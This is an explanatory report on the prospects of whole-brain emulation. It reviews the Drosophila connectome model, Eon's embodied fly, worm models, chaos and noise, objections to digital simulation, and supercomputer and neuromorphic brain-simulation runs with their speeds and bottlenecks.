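The best test of simple model neurons in a whole-brain simulation comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's wiring diagram into a network of 127,400 identical integrate-and-fire neurons. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the neurotransmitter, which software identified from images, determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The team adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

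When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every run with the real wiring. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100. The model also made a prediction about two groups of touch neurons in the antenna, which connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming through 103 and 78 synapses. Although both groups have many direct connections, the model predicted that only the first would activate the grooming neuron strongly, because the second also excites neurons that appear to inhibit it. Recordings from flies confirmed the difference, but nobody has yet tested the explanation.

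Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of their model's 164 testable predictions were correct. Most were yes-or-no predictions about which cells respond to a taste or trigger a movement, and 106 came from a single screen. In that screen, the team used light to activate one cell type at a time and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no" for every type would have been right for 87%. The model identified ten of the 14 types that moved the proboscis. On the other 58 predictions, outside the screen, its accuracy was 84%.

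These results are impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But Shiu and colleagues tested only feeding and grooming, and they consider the model's absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate, so the results don't mean that it reproduces 91% of the fly's brain activity.

The failures indicate that the model lacked background activity and neuropeptides, small proteins that act as chemical messengers. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This may be why the model missed a cell type that probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It also missed a cell type called Usnea. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the cell. Simulating background activity and neuropeptides would take little extra computation, but the wiring diagram doesn't include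 either.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts touch and taste into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model and reads the output of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. It converts this output into simple instructions, such as "forward" or "turn", for controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate a walking fly.

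The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the controllers produce most of the visible behavior. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video.

Bing Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington supported this objection with an experiment. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they used a network based on a worm's wiring to control a digital fly's body. If a worm-based network can do that, lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model of a fly's brain is accurate.

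Eon Systems lists many of the same limits. The company chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and it describes the visual activity in the video as "decorative" because that activity hardly affects behaviour. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying uploading comes in levels. Critics answer that by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before it had a body. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

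Eon's fly shows that a brain-sized connectome model can exchange signals with a simulated body in a continuous loop, which any virtual human would also have to do. But it adds little evidence that the brain model is faithful. Repeating Shiu's shuffling test inside the loop would help, because if the fly behaved just as well with scrambled wiring, that would show the connectome wasn't responsible for the behavior. Eon's account includes no such test.

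### Why the worm is still unsolved

The worm *C. elegans* has about 400 times fewer neurons than the fly, but it has been harder to model from wiring alone. Many of its neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so the standard integrate-and-fire model doesn't suit them. The wiring diagram also lacks the strength of each synapse and doesn't always show whether a synapse excites or inhibits.

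Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated worm neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The wiring diagram predicted these responses poorly, partly because a neuron can release peptides that act on cells it doesn't touch.

Modellers can still make a virtual worm crawl. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics (2026)* describes BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of the worm's sensory and movement circuits to a simulated body and surroundings. But modellers can tune many wrong networks to produce a chosen behaviour, so crawling doesn't show that a model is faithful. A faithful emulation would also have to predict what happens when someone silences a neuron or puts the worm in a new situation. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want systematic experiments that stimulate each neuron and measure the effect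 on the others.

A reader commenting on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that large brains should be easier in this respect, because each neuron in a worm has its own job, while a larger brain has many similar neurons and may depend more on overall wiring. This is probably partly true, but human brains also rely on small groups of specialised cells. Only about 70,000 human neurons, less than a millionth of the total, make the peptide orexin, and people who lose most of them develop narcolepsy.

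### Inferring what the wiring diagram leaves out

A neuron's behaviour can be inferred from preserved tissue only if its structure predicts its function. Simone Holler and colleagues (2021) tested this for the strength of synapses. They recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope. The voltage change in the receiving cell rose in proportion to the size of the synapse, so a modeller could estimate a synapse's strength from an image.

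The sample was small and covered one kind of connection. The same study found that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average, which suggests it can release several packets of neurotransmitter at once. Synapse size may therefore predict the response to a single spike better than the response to a rapid burst.

Recordings of activity help to fill the gaps but often fit more than one model. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that drives a crustacean's stomach muscles, and found that very different combinations of channels and synapses produced nearly the same rhythm. A model that only has to reproduce the normal rhythm therefore doesn't need exact parameters, but an emulation with the wrong parameters might behave correctly until conditions change. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise say that passive recordings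 often can't determine a model's parameters.

They also consider the importance of glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions poorly understood. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between cells. They often don't show up in electron-microscope images, and Shiu's fly model omits them. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and in at least one case they help control behaviour. Yu Mu and colleagues (2019) put larval zebrafish in a virtual reality where swimming got them nowhere, and the fish gave up for a while. Calcium built up in glial cells called astrocytes during the failed attempts, and when the team disabled these cells, the fish gave up less.

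Slow processes like this should add little to the computing power needed. The main difficulty is finding out which of them matter and measuring them, because researchers have sensors for only a few of the brain's hundreds of chemical signals.

### Chaos and the noise floor

Chaos would make even a model with every parameter right diverge from its original, because a small error δ₀ grows roughly as

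δ(t) = δ₀·e^(λt)

where λ sets the rate of growth. More precise arithmetic barely helps. If errors grew tenfold every 50 milliseconds, a rounding error of one part in 10^7 would reach full size after 0.35 seconds. Nine more decimal digits of precision would delay that only until 0.8 seconds.

Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, that errors need only stay below the brain's own noise, depends on how large that noise is. Michael London and colleagues (2010) estimated it in living rats. They calculated that one extra spike in a cortical neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it contacts. Because such disturbances happen constantly, the cortex could not work reliably if it depended on the exact timing of every spike. The team inferred from this sensitivity that a neuron's voltage varies randomly by about 2 to 5 millivolts. An emulation would therefore not need to track each voltage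 to a thousandth of a millivolt.

Ghafourpour and colleagues counted how often their fast copies failed to fire when the detailed model did. For one class of human cell, this happened in 1.9% of cases. Living cells varied by 20% between repeated trials on the same measure, so the copies' error was well below the cells' own noise.

However, the effect of errors depends on whether they are independent as well as on their size. Suppose that a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs and a model gets each of them wrong by 1%. If the errors are independent, as rounding errors mostly are, they mostly cancel, and the total is wrong by about 0.01%. If they all go in the same direction, as they do when a model leaves out a neuromodulator, the total is wrong by the full 1%, and every neuron in the model shares the same bias.

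Readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* debate this using LSD as an example. One estimates that only about a microgram of a normal dose reaches the brain, or fewer than 20 molecules per synapse, yet the drug transforms a person's experience for hours. Another replies that LSD also clearly affects small samples of neurons in a dish, so laboratory tests would catch a modelling error of that kind. This reply is convincing only for errors that researchers know to look for. The noise standard should therefore apply to averages over many neurons and long periods as well as to individual cells, because small biases show up in those averages.

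### Arguments that no digital simulation would be enough

Some scientists and philosophers think that no amount of detail would make a digital model sufficient. If correct, some of their arguments would rule out simulation, while others would increase the computing power it requires.

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that the microtubules inside neurons hold quantum superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once. Quantum effects alone would only increase the computing power an emulation needs, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system. But simulating n linked two-state parts can require 2^n numbers, which for 300 parts exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking relied on large superpositions, an emulation would probably need a quantum computer.

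Max Tegmark (2000) calculated how long quantum superpositions could last in a warm, wet brain. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million sodium ions in two places at once. Collisions with nearby ions and water molecules would destroy that superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark got about 10^-13 seconds. Neurons operate over a thousandth of a second or longer, which is at least ten billion times as long.

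Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in their theory. They estimated that theirs would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, and suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might extend this. Even the longer figure is less than a millisecond, and no experiment has shown that neurons compute with superpositions. Ordinary quantum chemistry affects how ion channels work, but models can represent its effects with measured opening and closing rates.

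Penrose's other argument would rule out digital emulation entirely. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their thinking can't follow any such rules, and the brain must use some undiscovered physics that no computer can reproduce. The argument is weak because the statement is true only if the rules are consistent. A mathematician would have to know that the rules describing their own brain are consistent, and people make too many mistakes to be sure of that. The theorem doesn't rule out an emulation, which would make the same mistakes.

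In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel also argue that no digital computer could simulate a brain, because brains combine spikes with continuous electromagnetic fields in a way that no algorithm can capture. But computers routinely approximate continuous fields, and noise limits how much precision matters. If a voltage covers a range of 100 millivolts and noise blurs it by 0.1 millivolts, ten bits are enough to record it. If the fields prove important, modellers would have to calculate them too, so the argument supports only a higher estimate of the computation needed.

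The philosopher Paul Thagard (2022) argues that minds depend on what they are made of, because processing information takes energy and the amount depends on the material. This is a fair objection to the assumption that a mind could run equally well on any hardware. It shows that a simulation on less efficient hardware would need more power or run more slowly, not that it would fail.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) defend biological computationalism, the view that computation in the brain mixes continuous and discrete processes, depends on its energy supply and has no clean boundary between its levels, so that an algorithm can't be separated from the tissue that carries it out. Their main concern is consciousness. For a simulation's behaviour, their claim about levels matters most, because emulation is practical only if the scales can be separated. If they are right, the computation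 required could rise towards that of simulating molecules, but this would not make the simulation impossible in principle.

Spieler and colleagues' model is some evidence against the strongest form of that claim, since it used about 20 variables to reproduce the spikes of a simulated cell described by thousands of equations. But those equations left out the cell's metabolism, so the result cannot show whether metabolism matters. A better test would compare simple models with living neurons while the neurons' energy supply and chemical surroundings change.

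## Brain simulations run on supercomputers

Supercomputers have already simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The fastest published simulation of that size took 65 seconds of computing per simulated second. Arithmetic seems to account for little of that time. The processors mostly wait for messages from one another or for data from memory.

### One step of a simulation

Nearly all the largest runs use point neurons and advance time in fixed steps of 0.1 to 1 millisecond. The program divides the neurons among thousands of processes, each with its own share of memory. Each process usually also handles its neurons' incoming synapses.

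In each step, a process first updates its neurons by adding the input due in that step to each neuron's voltage and recording a spike for every neuron whose voltage crosses its threshold. Computers do this well because it repeats the same few operations on long rows of numbers.

The processes then exchange spikes. A spike takes only a few bytes, since it only has to identify the neuron that fired, but one neuron can have targets in thousands of processes. No process can move on until it has received every spike that is due, so the slowest message delays all the processes.

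Finally, each process delivers the spikes it has received. For each spike, it uses an index to find the synapses that the firing neuron makes on local cells, then adds each synapse's strength to the input of its target. Because signals take time to travel, the program schedules this input for a later step, based on the synapse's delay. Then the loop starts again.

If each neuron spikes once per second and the simulation advances in 0.1-millisecond steps, only one neuron in 10,000 fires in any step. *CORTEX* (Lyu, Sato and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with simulations of fluids or molecules, where nearly everything changes at every step, so processors stay busy. Detailed neuron models also keep processors busier, because each neuron needs a lot of arithmetic between messages. For large networks of point neurons, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of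 GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main bottleneck is sending spikes between nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine.

### The main runs compared

The table lists the main completed runs, along with simulations of two small circuits on ordinary hardware. A real-time factor below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of wiring | Real-time factor | Power |
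|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer (2013) | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | Random | 2,400 | Not published |
| 14,012 graphics processors (Fudan's Digital Brain) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | One person's brain scans, filled in at random | 65 to 119 | Not published |
| Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Mouse cell and connectivity atlases | At most 32 | Not published |
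| LineShine (CerebroSim, 2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | Brain scans, filled in at random | Unknown | Not published |
| Leonardo, 1,024 graphics processors | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | Random | Varied with memory settings | Not published |
| JUSUF, 32 graphics processors (macaque visual cortex) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | Macaque anatomy, filled in at random | 15 | Not published |
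| One server (patch of cortex) | About 100,000 | About a billion | Integrate-and-fire | Cortical statistics | 0.67 | About 470 watts |
| One RTX 4090 graphics card (same patch) | About 100,000 | About a billion | Integrate-and-fire | Cortical statistics | 0.27 | About 260 watts |

The 2013 run on Japan's K computer used 82,944 processors and took 40 minutes per simulated second, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). Markus Diesmann's team connected the neurons at random because they wanted to test the software and the machine rather than learn about the brain. Each synapse between excitatory neurons had 24 bytes of memory, which allowed its strength to change. Even if all 10.4 trillion synapses had needed that much, they would have filled only a quarter of the roughly one petabyte the simulation used. Much of the rest probably held the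 tables the program needed to find its synapses.

Diesmann predicted that exascale computers, which perform 10^18 operations per second, would be able to simulate a whole brain at this level, and hoped to see them within a decade. He was roughly right about the size of computer needed. Thirteen years later, an exascale machine called LineShine ran a network with 100 trillion synapses, although the synapses in that network can't change.

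K ran other large networks, including a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. Lyu and colleagues warn against comparing such runs directly, because some may use modelling shortcuts or less precise arithmetic.

### The Digital Brain

Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, describe the Fudan network in detail. One simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times per second on average, 79 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 119 seconds at 30. Computing time less than doubled while the firing rate more than quadrupled. A straight line through the lowest and highest figures implies that a simulated second would take about 49 seconds even if no neuron fired, and about 51 seconds at an average of one spike per second, which is closer to the rate in a real brain.

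Most of the 65-second run time can't be due to arithmetic. Simulating one second of this network at 7 spikes per second takes about 7 × 10^15 operations, using the counts from the earlier worked example. Spread over 65 seconds and 14,012 processors, that is about 8 billion operations per second for each processor, while graphics processors can typically perform trillions.

The network is also easier to run than a real brain would be because its neurons receive fewer synapses. They receive 1,000 on average, or 100 in the cerebellum, while Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the number in a human brain can be as high as 10,000. These averages imply a total of 23.9 trillion synapses, almost exactly half the published figure. One possible reason for the difference is that each connection acts through two kinds of receptor and is counted twice in the published figure.

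The program advances in one-millisecond steps, which changes the neurons' voltages by about 5% over one simulated second compared with much finer steps. The synapses have no delays, and their strengths don't change through learning. Golosio and colleagues point out that the program also doesn't store each synapse individually. The processors have 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than five bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses.

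### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues used Fugaku, K's successor, to simulate a smaller network with far more detailed neurons. They divided each of 9 million mouse neurons into hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that very detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

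These neurons are less complete than the number of compartments suggests. The web page for Neulite, the simulator the team used, lists them as "perisomatic", which in the Allen Institute's models means that only the area around the cell body has active ion channels, while the dendrites conduct passively. The neurons have realistic shapes, but their dendrites can't produce the local spikes that made rat and human pyramidal cells so hard to imitate.

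*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the run performed 7.31 PFlop/s (one PFlop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) on 145,728 nodes. Over the 32 seconds needed to compute each simulated second, that comes to about 26 billion operations per neuron. At the same rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is close to the corrected estimate for neurons with 10,000 compartments each, though the mouse neurons have only hundreds. Each compartment therefore took at least 20 times more arithmetic than the usual count allows, if the 32 seconds and the 7.31 PFlop/s describe the same run.

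Arkhipov also said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but he was describing the machine's capacity rather than the simulation's speed. Each node handled about 60 neurons in the mouse run and would have to handle nearly 40,000 for a macaque brain. If the computing time grew in proportion, one simulated second would take between five and six hours.

### Why CerebroSim used 1% of its machine

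CerebroSim is the largest of these simulations by number of synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained 24.44 PFlop/s. Each node can in theory perform 120.6 × 10^12 operations per second, so the nodes' combined peak is

18,432 × 120.6 × 10^12 = 2.22 × 10^18 FLOP/s

and the simulation used 24.44 × 10^15 / 2.22 × 10^18, or about 1.1% of it. The mouse cortex did little better, at about 1.6% of its nodes' peak.

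The main computation took roughly 2,900 seconds. Feng and colleagues don't state how much biological time it covered, so the real-time factor can't be calculated. It can't be calculated from the arithmetic rate either, because the number of operations per simulated second depends on the time step, the random background input and what the program counts as an operation.

The program ran as about 295,000 processes, and each sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message was 357 bytes. Network links reach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, and Feng and colleagues calculate that messages this small would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. The messages are small because few of a process's neurons fire in each step. Each process has about 290,000 neurons. If these fire three times per second and the step is 0.1 milliseconds, about 90 of them fire in each step,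 and identifying each one with four bytes makes a message of roughly 350 bytes.

Many earlier simulators avoided this problem by sending every spike to every process. Networks handle that pattern efficiently, but each process then has to sort through many spikes it doesn't need. CerebroSim instead bundles messages that share the next stage of their route, and processes along the way unpack the bundles and regroup the messages.

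It also uses the delays in the brain's wiring. A spike is due about 76 steps after it is fired, on average, so the program sends urgent spikes first and uses spare network time for the rest. Together these changes improved the simulator's performance by 59% to 262% over the standard method. A model without synaptic delays, such as the Digital Brain, cannot postpone spikes in this way.

Memory is the other bottleneck. The synapses of one sending neuron sit side by side in memory, but their targets are scattered, so the processor has to jump around memory and does little arithmetic at each location. A LineShine node can read about 8 trillion bytes per second from its fast memory, and it must perform about 15 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. In the earlier worked example, a synaptic event takes 10 operations on 18 bytes. At that ratio, the node would stay below 4% of its peak even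 if it read the data in perfect order, so 1.1% is not surprising for scattered data.

Threads within a process can also conflict when they update the same neuron at once. Programmers usually prevent this with locks, which make threads wait for one another. CerebroSim instead assigns each thread its own set of neurons, and the thread processes only the spikes sent to them. This removes the need for locks, but every thread must scan the whole list of incoming spikes.

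### Synapses made by formula

Like Izhikevich's earlier model, CerebroSim can regenerate its synapses instead of storing them. When a neuron fires, the program combines the neuron's identity with a fixed number and uses the result to seed a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program recovers the same targets, strengths and delays each time the neuron fires. It needs to store only the rules that describe how groups of neurons connect.

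In a test on 144 nodes, covering 0.78% of the brain, a more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8%. Feng and colleagues report no such measurement for the full network.

LineShine may not need this method just to store a brain-sized network. The nodes in the full run have about 10.6 petabytes of memory, or 106 bytes per synapse, though only 1.2 petabytes of that is fast. The machine could therefore already store the 1.8 petabytes needed for a real person's synapses, partly in its slower memory, but no one has mapped them.

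Regeneration can't reproduce a real person's wiring. It also doesn't suit learning, because the program has to store any change a synapse undergoes in response to its own history. If most synapses change, the memory savings largely disappear.

Adding more nodes speeds up the simulation as long as the nodes can communicate while they compute. Going from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes made the full network about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal of four. A network half that size ran only about 5.7 times faster on eight times as many nodes, because each node had too little computation left to fill the time spent on messages. Adding more of the same hardware is therefore a poor way to reach high speeds.

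### Jülich's plans for JUPITER

Diesmann's group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany wants to simulate a network the size of the human cortex while storing every synapse. Golosio, Diesmann and colleagues project that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, could hold 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses. That is nearly 40 times as many synapses as in the largest network they have run, which had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses and ran on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

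To estimate how large a network bigger machines could hold, the team had four processes each build its share of a huge network without the rest of it. This measures memory use and construction time, but not how fast the full network would run, because no spikes travel during the test.

The memory projection looks reasonable. On Leonardo, each processor had 64 gigabytes and held 2.53 billion synapses, or about 25 bytes per synapse. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) lists 23,536 chips for JUPITER, each with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. At about 25 bytes per synapse, they would hold about 9 × 10^13 synapses. However, 10^14 synapses shared among 2 × 10^10 neurons would average 5,000 per neuron, less than half the 11,250 in the network the team tested.

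News coverage has not clearly distinguished the projection from a completed run. In early 2026 Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had "demonstrated" that a network of this size could run on JUPITER, but also described the simulation as still in preparation. Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues (2026) acknowledge early access to JEDI, a small test system for JUPITER, in *Continuous benchmarking*.

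In June 2026, NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* featured four projects on the JUPITER supercomputer. One maps the human brain at cellular scale, but none simulates the cortex. As of early December 2026, Jülich does not seem to have announced a completed run at the projected size.

### Small circuits that run faster than real time

Ordinary computers can already simulate a small enough piece of brain faster than real time. The usual test is a 2014 model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with roughly 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. At first, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran it faster than real time on a single conventional server, with every synapse stored explicitly.

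*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares results from different machines. The server had a real-time factor of 0.67. A single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for games, reached 0.27, or nearly four times real-time speed. The same software can't exceed about ten times real-time speed on graphics cards, because starting each stage of a time step takes a few microseconds.

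These results include energy measurements, which the large runs lack. The RTX 4090 used 0.074 microjoules per synaptic event. At that rate, simulating a brain with 10^14 synaptic events per second in real time would take about 7.4 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. This estimate excludes the energy a larger machine would need for extra communication.

Connecting many such patches slows the simulation, so the speed of one patch is a poor guide to the speed of a brain made of many. An older graphics card, the V100, runs the single patch at a real-time factor of 1.8. Golosio and colleagues used 32 of these cards to simulate 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with one patch on each card, and the factor rose to 15. The software and the patches differ somewhat between the two simulations, so communication may not explain the whole eightfold difference.

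### What a brain-sized network leaves out

Simulating a network at full size has scientific value. Senk and colleagues note that modellers of smaller networks have to thin out the connections, which can change how the network behaves, and that a full-density model removes this uncertainty. Diesmann argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't. Neither point requires realistic wiring, and the wiring in the human-scale runs doesn't match a real brain's.

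Both the Digital Brain and CerebroSim base their wiring on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. In CerebroSim, an average cortical voxel contains nearly 900,000 neurons. The amount of grey matter determines how many neurons the program puts in each voxel, and a scan of the brain's nerve tracts determines how likely two voxels are to be connected. The program then chooses the individual synapses at random.

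The scans contain very little information compared with the network. The Digital Brain has 23,863 voxels, and the scan shows connections between about 0.7% of the possible voxel pairs. This gives about 4 million measured connection strengths for 47.8 trillion synapses, or about one for every 12 million synapses. Only about half of those measurements are independent, because the scan doesn't show which way signals travel along a tract.

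Lu and colleagues compared the Digital Brain's activity with scans of the person it was based on, one of the paper's authors. At rest, the average correlation was 0.93. But the team had adjusted the model's synaptic strengths to fit those same scans, so the correlation mostly measures how well the fitting worked. They had also fitted a much smaller version, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and found that larger networks with the same settings gave very similar signals. If so, a match with brain scans is little evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons are modeled correctly, or even necessary.

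A visual task was a harder test. The team fitted the input to the primary visual area from the person's scans and let the rest of the network respond. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53, and in the brainstem it was 0.35. The simulated activity also predicted how pleasant the person found each of 30 pictures, with a correlation of 0.575. Some of that success may come from the real brain activity that the team fed in rather than from the simulation.

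CerebroSim has had less testing against real brains. Feng and colleagues show that its neurons fire more irregularly in a version meant to represent epilepsy than in a normal one. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scans, and hope that better models of blood flow will reduce it.

Statistical checks on spikes have a similar weakness. Senk and colleagues describe a study of the one-square-millimetre model in which replacing the varied strengths of its synapses with their averages left the correlations between neurons unchanged. This is convenient for studying the general behaviour of cortex, but it is a serious limitation for copying a mind, because a person's memories probably depend on the differences between synapses that these checks fail to detect.

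The Digital Brain, CerebroSim and the Fugaku mouse cortex also don't learn, because their synapses keep fixed strengths. Arkhipov says the mouse model lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input too, and that much more data is needed to include them properly.

The mathematician Thomas Nowotny, one of Senk's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain". The Digital Brain comes closest to representing a particular person, since its large-scale wiring follows one person's scans. But its individual synapses are drawn at random, so it can't contain that person's memories.

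## Measurements on neuromorphic machines

Supercomputers spend most of a brain simulation waiting for messages or for data from memory. Neuromorphic chips reduce both delays by storing each neuron's data beside the circuit that uses it. A model of the whole fruit-fly brain has run on 12 such chips at up to 80 times faster than real time. But the largest neuromorphic machines have room for only about a thousandth of a human brain's synapses, and few researchers have measured how much energy the chips use when simulating realistically wired networks.

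### How the chips work

A graphics processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips and is fastest when thousands of cores apply the same operation to long, regular blocks of numbers. It is therefore poorly suited to the scattered synapses of a brain model.

A digital neuromorphic chip is a grid of small cores. In the usual arrangement, which *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) describes, each core holds a few hundred to a few thousand neurons and the synapses that end on them. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message to every core that holds one of its targets. The receiving core looks up the synapse's strength in its own memory and adds it to the target's input, so a synapse needs no work until a spike arrives.

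The neurons themselves are less event-driven than usually described. On Loihi, Intel's first neuromorphic chip, each core updates all its neurons at every time step, and no core can start the next step until the slowest has finished. The same mix of methods needed the least arithmetic in the earlier worked example.

Digital designs differ mainly in how freely a programmer can change the neuron model. Intel's newer chip, Loihi 2, has 128 specialised cores that run short neuron programs in whole-number arithmetic. SpiNNaker2 uses a mesh of ARM cores, the small general-purpose processors found in phones, so it can run almost any neuron model that fits in its memory. Darwin-III, a chip from Zhejiang University and Zhijiang Laboratory, has its own instruction set for spiking networks.

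Physicists at Heidelberg University built BrainScaleS, an analog chip on which each neuron is a small electrical circuit. The circuit's voltage roughly follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, so the chip doesn't need to calculate it. The time the voltage takes to settle, τ in that equation, is the circuit's capacitance divided by its conductance. In a real neuron, τ is often 10 to 20 milliseconds. The chip's capacitors are tiny and its conductances comparatively large, so on the current version, BrainScaleS-2, the voltage settles about 1,000 times faster. The first version ran 10,000 times faster than real neurons.

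This acceleration needs no arithmetic, but every neuron and synapse needs its own physical circuit. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so 10^14 synapses would take about 760 million chips. The wiring between chips must also carry spikes at the accelerated rate. If each neuron fires 10 times per biological second, a chip produces about five million spikes per real second, and a delay of one millisecond in the brain must shrink to one microsecond on the machine. A large accelerated machine would therefore probably reach the limits of its wiring long before those of its neurons.

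A *memristor* is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has previously flowed through it, so it can store a synapse's strength as a conductance G. A voltage V drives a current G·V through it, and in a grid of memristors the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. The grid therefore multiplies all the inputs by their synaptic strengths and sums the results in one step, without fetching anything from memory. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) identifies unreliable components, especially memristors, as a bottleneck.

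*Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports on another chip that stores data and computes in a single memory array. The comparison is with Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020. This best-case ratio is weak evidence about simulating whole brains because it doesn't measure how the chip would perform as part of a much larger machine.

### The largest machines

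In 2024, Intel built Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. China's newer Darwin Monkey has more neurons, according to Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025). insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports its synapse count.

There are also two recent SpiNNaker2 machines. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes NERL Braunfels, which has 1,152 chips. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports the installation of JUBIS, which has 656,640 cores, or 4,320 chips at 152 cores per chip. With as many neurons per chip as NERL Braunfels, JUBIS could hold about 660 million neurons.

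| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 Loihi 2 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2,600 watts at most |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 Darwin-III | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 watts in typical use |
| NERL Braunfels | 1,152 SpiNNaker2 | 175 million | – | – |
| JUBIS | 4,320 SpiNNaker2 | About 660 million | – | – |

These figures are maximum capacities, and the machines may not have run networks that large. Darwin Monkey has fewer neurons than the roughly 6 billion in a whole macaque brain, although Zhejiang University compares the two counts. The gap in synapses per neuron is wider. Darwin Monkey has room for about 50 per neuron and Hala Point for 111, while a human brain with 10^14 synapses averages nearly 1,200.

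Intel says Hala Point can run all 1.15 billion of its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster. The first figure is consistent with the machine's rated 240 trillion neuron operations per second, which would allow that speed if each step simulated about 0.1 milliseconds.

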